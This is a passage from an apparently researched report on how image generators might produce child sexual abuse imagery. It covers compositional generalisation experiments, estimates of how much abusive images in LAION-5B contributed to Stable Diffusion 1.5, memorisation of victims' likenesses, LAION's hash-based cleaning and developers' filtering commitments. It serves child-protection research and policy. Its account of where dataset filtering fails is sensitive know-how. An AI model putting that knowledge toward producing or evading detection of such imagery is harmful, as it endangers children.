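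Capability is the better measure of risk here, since people who want abusive images will try hard to get them. Measuring capability also weakens the hopeful conclusion about thresholds. A developer who removed more than 98% of the pictures of glasses, cutting them from 4,000 to 64, would still have a model that could produce the combination about one time in eleven. Kale and colleagues think partial cleaning may work but that "the bar is high", and they don't know how the threshold changes in models larger than theirs, which were small and drew only low-resolution faces.

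### Why some combinations fail

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, got a much weaker result from the same celebrity portraits. They trained a model on smiling women, unsmiling women and unsmiling men, then asked it for smiling men. A classifier found a smiling man in only 2.5% of the pictures. When they changed the training to encourage the model to treat gender and smiling as independent, the figure rose to only 8.6%.

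They argue that ordinary training copies whatever correlations the data contain. If no man in the data smiles, the model learns that men don't smile. In their view, when a model does produce an unseen combination, it does so "by accident rather than design". *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) describes a related failure, in which models trained without images of blond women gave them beards. Okawa and colleagues found the same problem with shapes. When they chose training images in which properties went together too consistently, the model drew small triangles instead of the small circles they had asked for, and adding the missing examples afterwards didn't fix the problem.

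Yet *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) reports much more success, also using CelebA. They trained a diffusion model on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling, and it drew convincing examples of the others, such as an unsmiling man with blond hair. A different type of model, which builds images from a fixed set of discrete tokens, produced badly distorted faces on the same task.

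The labels may explain part of the disagreement. In further tests with simple shapes, Farid and colleagues found that their diffusion model combined properties well when the labels were complete and exact. When they left out each label one time in ten, the model usually failed on at least some unseen combinations. Replacing exact values with broad categories, such as "red" for a precise hue, also made it less reliable. Gaudi and colleagues used a standard training method that hides some labels from the model, which could have had a similar effect.

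Captions from the web use broad words and leave out most of what a picture shows, so a model trained on them starts at a disadvantage. Farid and colleagues note that varied data can make up for this, because a model trained on images that show a property in many different settings can learn what the captions fail to mention.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on coloured shapes, varying how many colours each shape appeared in while keeping the number of images at about 15,000. When each shape came in two colours on average, the models got about 40% of the unseen pairs of shape and colour right. With six or more colours, they got all of them right. Adding more images of pairs already in the data brought no consistent improvement.

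The models were much worse at going beyond the range of their training data. Sethi and colleagues trained one to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew intermediate sizes correctly 97% of the time, but sizes outside the range only about half the time, and it failed consistently at 27 pixels and above. Training on eight times as much data made no clear difference. A model may therefore pair familiar things well but be unable to draw a familiar thing in an unfamiliar form.

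Some kinds of combination are also harder than others. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), models did best with new pairings of colours, less well with those of a colour and a number of objects, and worst with those of a colour and a spatial arrangement. They did worse at all three as the researchers withheld more combinations from training. More training images helped but did not stop the decline. In a more realistic test with everyday objects, models asked for two objects that had never appeared together in training often drew only one.

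Strong learned associations can have the same effect in large models. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. A model may be able to draw dolphins and thorns separately, but its training data contains so many smooth dolphins that it tends to leave the thorns out.

Scale probably helps mostly by supplying more of the parts and more variety in how they appear. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP models, which match images with text, handled new combinations of objects better when the separate objects had appeared more often in the training data. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that very large models may have already learned so many parts that most things new to them are new combinations of those parts. But scale hasn't removed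 the weaknesses. Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models. None followed instructions about an object's size, and the best drew the right number of objects only 58% of the time.

### From glasses to abusive images

Several of these findings suggest that a model could combine children with sexual content. Both are plentiful in web-scale data unless a developer removes them. Auditors found that roughly 1% of the images in the CommonPool dataset came from pornographic sites, and the same share of a billion images would be ten million. Children appear in a wide variety of places, poses and styles, and such variety helped most in the experiments by Sethi and colleagues. The small models in these studies all had far less data to learn from.

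The success rate also doesn't have to be high. Gaudi and colleagues reasonably treat 2.5% as a failure because they want models that people can control, but that is still one picture in 40. Someone who can generate hundreds of pictures cheaply may not care how many are useless.

CSAM is also a much broader concept than those in the experiments, such as a blond person with glasses. The American definition covers anyone under 18 and many kinds of conduct, so many more pictures would meet it. The two parts of the definition are also hard to separate cleanly in real data. Age is continuous, some adults look younger than 18, and nudity in art or medicine is not sexual but resembles images that are. A researcher can guarantee that no training image shows both blond hair and glasses, but a developer can't sort billions of web images that cleanly. Models trained on those images may have seen many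 pictures that come close to the combination, which would make it easier to produce.

The strongest reason for doubt is that glasses may be an unusually easy test. Hair and glasses occupy different parts of a portrait, and Bradley's theory says two instructions should combine well in that case. Age and sexual content both affect how the whole body looks, so a model would have to separate them in its internal features. Bradley's results for SDXL suggest that large models can do this to some extent, but those results concern harmless subjects.

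Anatomy adds to the difficulty. Children's bodies differ from adults' in more than size, and a model that had learned about sexual content only from adults would have no examples of what it was being asked to draw. The beards on blond women suggest that adult features would likely carry over and make the person look older. Whether a model could avoid this error depends on whether the task is more like combining two familiar properties in a new way, which models often do well, or like drawing a circle bigger than any in the training data, which they do badly. No published experiment settles this question.

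The cues that reveal a person's age are also subtler than hair colour. They include the proportions of the face and body, skin, height and clothing, and they have to agree with one another. If the chances of getting each cue right multiply, every extra cue lowers the chance that the whole picture is convincing. Sexual conduct can also involve more than one person, and the models of Jeong and colleagues performed worst on new arrangements of several things.

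Realism is harder to judge from these studies because most of the experiments count a picture as correct if a classifier detects the right properties, and a crude or distorted picture can pass. But large commercial models draw far more realistic people than the small models in the experiments, so realism is probably a weaker obstacle than the tests suggest. An image also doesn't have to be convincing to do harm or, in Britain, to break the law.

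Creţu and colleagues tested the filtering of training data using children with glasses as a proxy for abuse images. They chose glasses partly because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. They accept that real abuse images are more complex, that their test covered only pictures with faces, and that they can't confirm how well it represents real abuse images. A proxy that changed the whole body would be a more demanding test, but, as they point out, researchers might need a larger training dataset before even an unfiltered model could draw it.

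## How much of the ability comes from the abusive images themselves?

Nobody appears to have measured this. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the contaminated model whose training is best documented, the abusive images probably account for only a small part of the general ability. Known abusive images made up fewer than one in two million of the pictures in its main dataset. Ordinary pictures of children and of adult sexual activity were tens of thousands of times more common, so the model had plenty of other material to combine. The abusive images may contribute much more to the model's ability to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

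### Defining the contribution

The contribution of the abusive images is the difference they make to the finished model. Let A(D) be the ability of a model trained on dataset D, for example the chance that one attempt produces an abusive image, and let C be the abusive images in D. Their contribution is

$$\Delta = A(D) - A(D \setminus C)$$

where D∖C is the same dataset without them. This is a counterfactual quantity, because it compares a model that somebody trained with one that they could have trained but didn't.

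Suppose a model trained on all the data generates an abusive image in 10% of attempts, and a model trained without the abusive images does so in 9% (both numbers are invented). The abusive images contribute one percentage point. Someone who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need 29 attempts with the first model and 32 with the second, so removing those images from the training data would make the model hardly any safer.

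The contributions of different sources don't have to add up to the whole. Suppose a third model, trained on the abusive images but on no adult sexual material, succeeds in 4% of attempts. Removing the abusive images from the full dataset then lowers the success rate from 10% to 9%, while removing the adult material lowers it from 10% to 4%. Those drops total seven points. Either source can supply the other three, so removing only one source doesn't affect them. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the ability comes from contamination in general, because the answer depends on what else is in the dataset.

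The answer also depends on which ability A measures. Abusive images in the training data might barely change how often a model succeeds but make its pictures more realistic, or make some of them resemble a real child.

### Why nobody has measured it

In his audit, Thiel tried to find out how much of a role CSAM had played in training, but he could only count the images in the dataset, not measure their effect on a model. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing nearly all the abusive images, say 99.9%, would stop a model from learning to generate such images.

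Almost nobody can legally train a model on CSAM, and Kale and colleagues note that the police, who can, may lack the money or technical expertise. Testing the effect of particular training images would be expensive even if the images were legal. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied how many pictures of a person or an artist's work a model needs before it can imitate them. Their ideal experiment would train a series of models that differ only in the number of those pictures. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a single subject with 100,000 available images.

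Chance also makes the effect of the abusive images hard to measure. Two models trained on identical data differ slightly if the software shuffles the images differently or adds different noise. A few thousand images among billions might make less difference than that, so a researcher would have to control the randomness or train several pairs of models.

Comparing existing models is a poor substitute for comparing a matched pair. Stable Diffusion 2 had far fewer sexual images in its training data than version 1.5, but it also had a different text encoder, so nobody can attribute a difference between them to the abusive images. Comparing models trained on LAION-5B before and after its cleaning would have a similar problem, because LAION removed about 65 million other entries along with the known abusive ones. Creţu and colleagues trained matched pairs with the same starting weights, image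 order and noise, but they removed images of children, so their results measure what images of children contribute.

### How often the images came up in training

LAION stresses that the contaminated fraction was small. The 1,008 links that Thiel had validated were 0.000017% of LAION-5B, and the 2,236 that LAION matched were 0.000038%. Only some of these could have been used to train Stable Diffusion, which was trained mostly on the part of the dataset with English captions. The three hash lists produced 1,257 matches in that part, but some entries were on more than one list. If the lists overlap there as much as they do in the whole dataset, the matches represent about 1,000 different entries.

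How often those entries came up depends on how long training lasted. Each training step updated the model's weights once, using 2,048 images. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes how the developers trained the model in stages.

| Stage | Source of the images | Steps | Images drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English part of LAION-5B | 237,000 | 485 million |
| 2 | High-resolution images from all of LAION-5B | 194,000 | 397 million |
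| 3 | Larger English images that software rated as attractive | 515,000 | 1,055 million |
| 4 | A newer selection of images rated as attractive | 595,000 | 1,219 million |
| Total | | 1,541,000 | 3,156 million |

The English part holds about 2.3 billion images. If the abusive ones were as likely as any others to come up at each stage, the expected number of exposures is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}541{,}000 \times 2{,}048}{2.3 \times 10^9} \approx 1{,}400$$

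An exposure is one use of one of these images in training, so a single image can account for several exposures. The first stage of training covered only about a fifth of the English part. The second went through its 170 million images more than twice, so an image that qualified for it would have been used repeatedly.

The estimate assumes that every link still worked when the developers downloaded the images, that the abusive images passed the later filters as often as other images did, and that the matches include all the abusive images. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The third stage filtered images by size, attractiveness and watermarks, and nobody has published how many abusive images passed. If none got beyond the first stage, the number of exposures falls to about 210. Stability AI says it filtered the data before training, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training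 data* (2023) also reports, and this could lower the number further.

The third assumption probably makes the estimate too low, because LAION's exact matching could have missed resized copies. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites a finding that almost a third of the two billion images behind the first Stable Diffusion models were near-duplicates. Multiplying the estimate by five, the top of Thiel's guessed range, gives about 7,000 exposures, still only one in 450,000.

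The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much material the model had for combining concepts. Creţu and colleagues estimate that 7% of the images in CC3M, another web-scraped dataset, show children. At that rate, Stable Diffusion's training would have included about 220 million exposures to pictures of children. LAION removed about 3% of its entries to make a version without most sexual images, and 3% of the training exposures would be nearly 100 million. For each exposure to a known abusive image, there would have been more than 150,000 to pictures of children and nearly 70,000 to sexual images. The later filters may have changed these proportions, but only an enormous change would have made the abusive images a large part of the training data.

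### How many examples a model needs

A model can learn from a tiny fraction of a huge dataset, for example by picking up the style of a minor painter. Verma and colleagues use the term "imitation threshold" for the number of training images of a subject at which a model begins to imitate it recognisably.

The researchers couldn't afford to train new models, so they compared subjects that appeared in the training data at different frequencies. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two groups of 400 artists, estimated how many pictures of each the data contained, and had the model generate new ones. Software scored how closely the new pictures resembled the training images. They then ordered the subjects by frequency and took the threshold to be the point where the scores jumped.

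| Subject | Threshold, early Stable Diffusion models | Threshold, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities' faces | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians' faces | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

The 364 images a model needed to learn to imitate a celebrity were 0.000016% of the English part of LAION-5B, almost exactly the fraction that LAION gives for the abusive links Thiel validated. The fraction for classical art styles was about 0.000005%. By this arithmetic, the abusive images were not too rare for a model to learn from.

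The method depends on strong assumptions. Verma and colleagues assume that a celebrity with 300 pictures is a fair substitute for another whose pictures have been cut to 300. They also assume that nothing else affects both a subject's frequency and how well the model imitates it, and that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns. They grant that these assumptions may not hold in general. Still, people's judgements of whether the model had imitated a celebrity agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time, so the threshold is a reasonable guide for faces.

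The celebrity experiment is a much weaker guide for abusive images. About 1,000 abusive images is well above any threshold in the table, but a celebrity's pictures all show the same face, usually with the same name in the caption. The abusive images show different children in different situations, and their captions may not describe what they show. Even a single face can be hard to learn when most of the pictures include other people. One celebrity in the experiment appeared in 706 images, only six of which showed her alone, and the model imitated her badly.

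Abusive images may also have more influence than their number suggests, because the model has already learned from other pictures what people look like. The abusive images add examples of the combination itself, including details that a model combining separate concepts would probably get wrong, such as a child's anatomy. A small number of them could improve realism even if they hardly changed how often the model succeeded.

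Imitation thresholds can't show which of these possibilities is right. A model that imitates a celebrity's face must have learned it from pictures of that person, because the data has no other source for it. But a model can arrive at the general concept of child sexual abuse either by learning from abusive images or by combining the two concepts. If it could already combine them, it could have more than enough abusive images to learn from and still gain almost nothing from them.

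### Memorisation and the likeness of victims

Memorisation means that a model can reproduce a particular training image almost exactly. It is much rarer than imitation, in which the model makes new pictures of a recognisable person or style. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion on the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and obtained 109 near-copies, or about one for every 3,200 images. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 copies in the data. The paper also tested 10,000 of the most unusual images and recovered none.

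Google's Imagen model memorised more, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images and three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Duplication makes memorisation much more likely, but a large enough model can memorise an image that isn't duplicated. The result for Stable Diffusion is therefore reassuring only about models of similar size and training.

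Among the images recovered from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. This matters for victims because a model can learn a real child's likeness only from pictures of that child, not by combining pictures of other people. If all of those pictures are abusive, removing them removes the model's ability to reproduce the child's likeness, but may leave its general ability to generate abusive images almost intact.

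Stable Diffusion probably learned little or nothing of most victims' likenesses from LAION-5B. The matches from Thiel's search for similar images averaged about two copies per picture, whereas memorised images typically have 100 or more. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, it took more than 200 pictures of the same person to imitate a face without copying a photograph. The English part of LAION-5B contained only about 1,000 known abusive images, so very few children could have appeared in them that often.

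Some images may be exceptions to this average, however. Images of some victims have circulated for decades, and a few may have had many copies in the data. In a passage of his report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel singled out repeated identical images as a problem because they reinforce the images of specific victims.

Gupta (2024) argues in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* that the weights of a model trained on CSAM can contain "near-perfect representations" of the original images. This is fairly plausible for the models he is discussing, which offenders have fine-tuned, because a small set of images can leave a strong trace in such a model. It would be misleading to say the same of a base model like Stable Diffusion, from which Nasr and colleagues could recover only a tiny minority of even the most duplicated images.

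The distinction may matter in court. Mai and colleagues explain that British and American guidance treats data that can be converted into an illegal image as equivalent to the image. A compressed file clearly qualifies because it can be turned back into the original picture. A model's weights hold patterns drawn from the whole dataset, and it is unsettled whether occasional memorisation makes them "convertible".

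### Tracing a picture back to its sources

Data attribution methods are meant to identify which training images influenced a particular generated picture. If they worked well enough, an investigator could study a contaminated model without training a clean one for comparison.

The simplest way to look for the training images behind an output is to find ones that resemble it. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) warns that similar images aren't necessarily the ones whose removal would change the output. A generated picture of a brown dog on a beach may closely resemble one photograph in the data, but if the model learned about dogs and beaches from thousands of others, it would draw much the same picture without that photograph.

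More careful methods try to predict the effect of removal. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) describes one that makes a model "unlearn" a generated picture and then checks which training images it has also become worse at reconstructing. These should be the images it relied on. To test the ranking, a researcher removes the K images at the top, retrains the model, and measures

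$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(\hat{z};\, \theta_{-K}) - \mathcal{L}(\hat{z};\, \theta)$$

where ẑ is the generated picture, θ is the original set of weights, θ₋K is the set after retraining, and L is the error in reconstructing the picture. A good ranking produces a large increase in error. The researcher can also start both models from the same random noise and see how far their pictures differ.

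This is the same counterfactual comparison applied to one picture at a time, and confirming the answer requires retraining, which is practical on a small scale. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) reports removing the 1,000 most influential images and retraining, but only for 60 generated pictures and on two small datasets, CIFAR2 and ArtBench2. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) explores a way to avoid retraining by switching off parts of a model, and tests it on handwritten digits and celebrity faces. Both papers work at a far smaller scale than that of a model trained on billions of images.

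Applying attribution to CSAM also raises legal problems. The usual methods compare a generated picture, which in this case would be illegal to make, with training images that would be illegal to hold. Kale and colleagues say only that attribution could help identify the training images that contribute to a model's ability.

To measure how much of a model's ability to generate abusive images comes from the abusive images in its training data, researchers would have to remove all of those images, retrain the model, and test how often it still succeeds over many attempts. Tracing a single output to the training images that influenced it would not be enough, even if the tracing were perfect. Suppose a method correctly found that ten abusive images had strongly influenced an output. Without them, the model might have produced a different but equally abusive picture by combining what it had learned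 from ordinary images.

### What Thiel, Thorn and LAION each claim

Thiel wrote that the amount of CSAM in LAION-5B did not necessarily mean that it had drastically changed the model's output, beyond what the model could do by combining the concepts of children and sexual activity, but that "it likely does still exert influence". Fortune reported the likely influence but left out the comparison, which made contamination sound more important than Thiel had.

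He was more direct in his interview with Hendrix, where he attributed the ability of the early Stable Diffusion models to a combination of the abusive material, pictures of children and adult sexual images. He said he had begun the project hoping that finding and deleting the abusive images would be enough, but had come to think that the datasets needed much bigger changes, such as removing explicit material or images of children. Part of his reason was practical, since publishing a corrected dataset could reveal which links were illegal. But removing either kind of image also makes much more sense if combining the two is an important source of the ability.

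Thorn gives the two causes more equal weight. Its *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" for several reasons, including the CSAM in the model's training data and the mixture of adult sexual images with ordinary pictures of children. Thorn doesn't estimate how much CSAM a model needs to learn the concept directly, or say which cause mattered more.

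Thorn also points out that a model trained with CSAM has different weights from one trained on the same data without it. But removing any other thousand pictures would change the weights too, so the difference in weights is not evidence of a difference in ability. Thorn also thinks that cleaner data and other precautions by the original developers would probably have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had taken the same care. This judgement is more informative, and Thorn had little reason to understate the benefits of clean data, because it campaigns for developers to clean theirs.

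LAION's argument is mainly about the number of links. LAION doesn't claim that the images had no effect on models, and its percentages wouldn't support that claim, because a model can learn to imitate a painter from few pictures.

Thiel's position fits the evidence best. The abusive images could have influenced Stable Diffusion 1.5, especially its realism and its likenesses of victims whose images appeared many times in the data, but the model had so much other material to combine that it would probably have had most of the general ability without them. This conclusion is less certain for other models. The share of harmful images of minors in the NudeNet collection was roughly 2,000 times the rate of known matches in the English part of LAION-5B. A generator trained mainly on pictures from adult websites could have a share similar to NudeNet's, and it would also have fewer ordinary pictures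 of children to combine with sexual content. Contamination could then account for much more of its ability.

### The harm to the children in the images

The case for removing abusive images would stand even if an experiment showed that the contribution Δ was zero, because training on them can itself victimise the children again, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue. A child in one of these photographs could not have consented to its use.

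Thorn calls finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data an "ethical imperative", because the images record some of the worst moments of a child's life. It extends the concern to everything a contaminated model produces, since the abusive images helped shape the weights used to make even innocent pictures. A survivor may reasonably object to a company profiting from any use of a model trained partly on images of her abuse, though some people may find the concern too broad because the effect on a picture of a mountain must be minute.

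Survivors may also judge partial cleaning differently from engineers. An engineer might be satisfied with removing 99.9% of the abusive images if the rest no longer affected what the model could do, but images of the children in the remaining 0.1% would still be in the training data. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies ask survivors for their views on partial cleaning.

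## What does removing known abuse images from a dataset achieve?

Removing known abuse images keeps them out of future training runs, so images of those children are no longer used this way. It probably does little to stop a model trained on the remaining data from generating abusive images, because the dataset still contains ordinary pictures of children and sexual images of adults. It also does not change models that developers trained before the removal.

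LAION-5B is the best-documented case. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 and released a new version eight months later, without 2,236 links to known or suspected abuse images. Many developers of image models now say they screen their data before training, but few publish enough for outsiders to judge how well they do it.

### How LAION cleaned the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel published his audit. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and stressed that its datasets contain only links. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law requires people to delete such data immediately. LAION also deleted copies on the computers it could reach, and urged other users to delete the dataset or remove the suspect links.

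LAION complained that it had learned of the problem from Bloomberg, one day before the audit came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or even months. Researchers who find a security flaw normally warn the people responsible first, so that they can fix it before publicity attracts anyone who might exploit it. The complaint is reasonable, since the dataset was still public and some of its links still worked. But an earlier warning would not have affected the copies that people had already downloaded, and LAION had taken seven months to remove the entry that somebody reported in 2022.

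To clean the dataset, LAION had to find illegal images without looking at them. It used cryptographic hashes of the images, which it had calculated in early 2023 to detect tampering. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that an attacker could tamper with a dataset of links by replacing the linked images, and a replacement image has a different hash from the original. LAION compared the stored hashes with lists from the two hotlines, C3P and the IWF, and from Thiel. It also compared hashes of the web addresses, and deleted every matching entry without opening the links.

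| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Matching entries in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each entry once | | 2,236 |

LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent it in two lists. The linked pictures might reveal private information about children but showed nothing illegal.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries that LAION's software had rated as probably sexual and whose captions contained suspicious words. LAION chose these words with advice from child-protection organisations. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most of the sexual images. These larger cuts may remove some abusive images that were not on any list. They also mix the illegal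 links with millions of harmless ones, so comparing the cleaned dataset with the original does not reveal which links were illegal.

LAION counts 5.53 billion entries in Re-LAION-5B, roughly 320 million fewer than in the original. The removals it describes account for only part of that difference.

People who want either version must give their affiliation and accept conditions on its use. LAION advises against using the data in industry, and especially against using it unmodified to build products. Companies trained commercial models on the original dataset even though LAION had advised caution with it.

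### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION first describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on links to material that the IWF and C3P knew about in July 2024. Later in the same announcement, it calls the number an upper bound on links to suspected CSAM in the original dataset, ignoring images that nobody had reported.

Even the narrower claim is doubtful, because exact hashes miss altered copies. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. With so much duplication, at least one of the listed images very likely has an altered copy elsewhere in the dataset.

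By LAION's own figures, the hotlines' lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 entries, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Thiel had searched LAION-5B itself, using perceptual hashes, a search for similar images and a classifier. Some of his suspected images may not have been CSAM, but if most were, the hotlines' lists, with more than 16 million hashes, missed a large share of the abusive images in the dataset.

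At least 1,400 of the hashes on Thiel's list matched nothing, and LAION does not explain why. The files may have changed slightly after LAION calculated its hashes and before Thiel's audit. If so, the dataset could still have contained links to the same pictures after LAION removed its matches, unless the larger cuts also removed those links.

The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of the total. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If the second catch contains few marked fish, the lake must hold many that they haven't caught. Here, Thiel's list and the hotlines' lists are the two catches, with about 625 entries in both (1,714 + 1,147 − 2,236), so the estimate is

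$$N \approx \frac{1{,}714 \times 1{,}147}{625} \approx 3{,}100$$

The method assumes that the two searches were independent and that every abusive image was equally easy to find, but neither assumption holds. Thiel relied partly on images that hotlines already knew, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Images that no hotline had seen were also harder for him to find. False matches on his list would raise the estimate. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the true number was higher than LAION's total, even for the kinds of image that these searches were good at finding.

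LAION responds to higher estimates by saying that many of the matched links were probably dead. It subtracts the 1,008 links that were live in December 2023 from the 2,236 matched links and concludes that the other 1,228 very likely no longer worked. That conclusion would follow only if Thiel had checked all 2,236 links, but he tested only a selection of the dataset. Some of the links matched by the hotlines' lists could have been live ones that he never checked.

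LAION was also worried that about 1,000 links to well-known abuse images still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset, and it urged the police to do more to shut down the sites hosting them. Dataset builders would collect fewer abusive images if hosts removed them faster. But builders should still check the hash lists, as LAION now recommends to everyone who collects images from the web. It concluded that even the best automatic filters are not reliable enough without these lists.

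### Old copies and datasets built from them

Re-LAION-5B gives people who still have the original dataset a safe way to clean it. They can compare their copy with the new version and delete everything the new version leaves out, without learning which entries were illegal. This works only if they know which link each of their images came from. Cleaning is also voluntary, and nobody can check who has done it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that material on the internet becomes very hard to control once it has spread.

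Many people never had the whole of LAION-5B, only a smaller dataset built from it. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) show in *MONET* how the builder of such a dataset can benefit from LAION's work. They assembled a training set of 104 million images, nearly half of them from the English part of LAION-5B. They kept a LAION image only if it also appeared in the safer version of Re-LAION-5B. This filter removed 1.29 million images, and software that detects sexual content removed another 1.19 million. They then checked by hand the 100 images closest to a small set of sexual ones and found nothing else harmful.

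This is a sensible procedure, but the comparison with Re-LAION-5B covered only the images from LAION. Another 18.5 million came from COYO, a separate collection that draws on the same archive of web pages, and for those Aubin and colleagues relied on the software. Deleting an image from LAION does not delete any copy in COYO, so a deleted image could still have entered the new dataset if the software failed to recognise it as sexual.

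Other dataset builders have been less careful. *SELECT* (2024), which compares ways of choosing training images, took some of its images from LAION-5B. It described its sources as "generally regarded as safe", although LAION had withdrawn LAION-5B over CSAM. It screened the images with a modified version of LAION's detector of sexual content, but LAION had already found that such filters could not guarantee a dataset free of CSAM.

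### Trained models and their components

When LAION released the cleaned dataset, Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That same week, Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, calling the removal a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Even if Runway had removed the model on the day of Thiel's audit, people who had already downloaded it would still have had their copies.

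Some developers may have trained models on the dataset without the abusive images, because they used a subset that excluded them or because the links to the images had died before they tried to download them. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* therefore goes too far in stating that any model trained on the dataset was trained on abusive material.

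A new model can also inherit contamination through a reused text encoder, even if its developer has removed every abusive image from the new dataset. LAION used its datasets for its work on OpenCLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. Training adjusts such a model until a picture and its caption produce similar numbers, so each abusive image can slightly alter how the model represents the words in its caption. A text encoder reused from a model trained on the original LAION-5B keeps those alterations.

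Abuse images used only to train a model's text encoder probably have little practical effect, because the encoder doesn't produce images and the image network still has to learn what things look like from its own training images. The encoder might help the network interpret requests unlike any caption in those images, but nobody appears to have measured this for CSAM. The ethical problem is harder to dismiss, because survivors who object to companies profiting from models trained on images of their abuse may object just as much when the images were used to train only one part of the model.

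Developers also reuse software that selects images. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is, helped select the data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that people have since used it to select images for companies' private datasets and to evaluate new models. Aubin and colleagues also used it. The predictor matters less for contamination than a text encoder does, because its scores affect which images a developer chooses but do not become part of the finished model.

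Some new models learn partly from pictures that older models made. About 14 million of the images that Aubin and colleagues collected are synthetic, and the company Black Forest Labs used pictures from its FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 models to train FLUX 3. If an older model had learned from abusive images, its harmless pictures would be very unlikely to pass on much of what it learned from those images. But a developer who trains on synthetic pictures should screen them, as Aubin and colleagues did, because a model can produce sexual images that nobody asked for.

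### What developers promised in 2024

Removing an image before training is much easier than removing its influence afterwards. In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments. Eleven companies have now signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not Midjourney or xAI. The signatories promise to avoid data sources with a known risk of containing CSAM, to detect and remove it from their training data, and to report confirmed cases. They also promise to address the risk of training on pictures of children together with adult sexual content.

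*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the companies' accounts of their first year, which Thorn did not audit. Google's account gives some of the most useful evidence that screening finds real material. In 2025 Google detected "a number of instances" of CSAM in datasets before it trained any model on them, and reported the instances to NCMEC. Many of those datasets came from sources that already had protections, such as Google Search, so even filtered data may need another check. Google did not publish the number of instances or the size of the datasets.

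Meta said it filters all its data sources for research models except data that people have fully reviewed and data from platforms that follow the industry's usual practices against CSAM. It decides which platforms qualify partly from what they say publicly about their own moderation. These exceptions could let abuse images into the data, because a platform can scan for them and still miss some.

Metaphysic, a film visual effects company, has people check every item it receives from film studios, and it found no CSAM. This is a much safer way to build a dataset, but nobody could check billions of web images this way. The company also uses software to separate sexual content from pictures of children. It reported that the software recognises sexual content about 95% of the time but is worse at estimating ages, which suggests that larger developers would also struggle to keep the two apart.

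Mistral AI said it had audited all of its datasets for CSAM, but Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this refers to its filtering of adult content. They add that CSAM can differ from other images with nudity, and that exploitative pictures of children may not involve nudity at all. Mistral made no image generator of its own and relied on Black Forest Labs for one. Thorn's first-year review, *Safety by Design* (2025), likewise warns that general filters for adult content may miss signals specific to CSAM, and recommends CSAM-specific tools and expert review. It also warns that removing CSAM is not enough on its own.

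Stability AI says in its own report that it compared hash lists from Thorn and the IWF with "a subset" of its current training data and found no matches. It does not say how large the subset was or how it chose it. The result is mildly reassuring about the images it checked, but the report's broader statement that the company has detected no CSAM in its training datasets could mislead readers who forget how little of the data it may have searched.

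### What developers publish about newer models

Black Forest Labs has published one of the clearer accounts of how it filters its training data. It joined the IWF in March 2025, which gave it access to the hotline's hash list. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) says the company removes known CSAM and several kinds of nude and pornographic images before training. The paper gives two reasons: a model might learn harmful features directly, and it might combine lawful ones into an unlawful picture. But it doesn't say how many images the company removed or how many matched the IWF's list.

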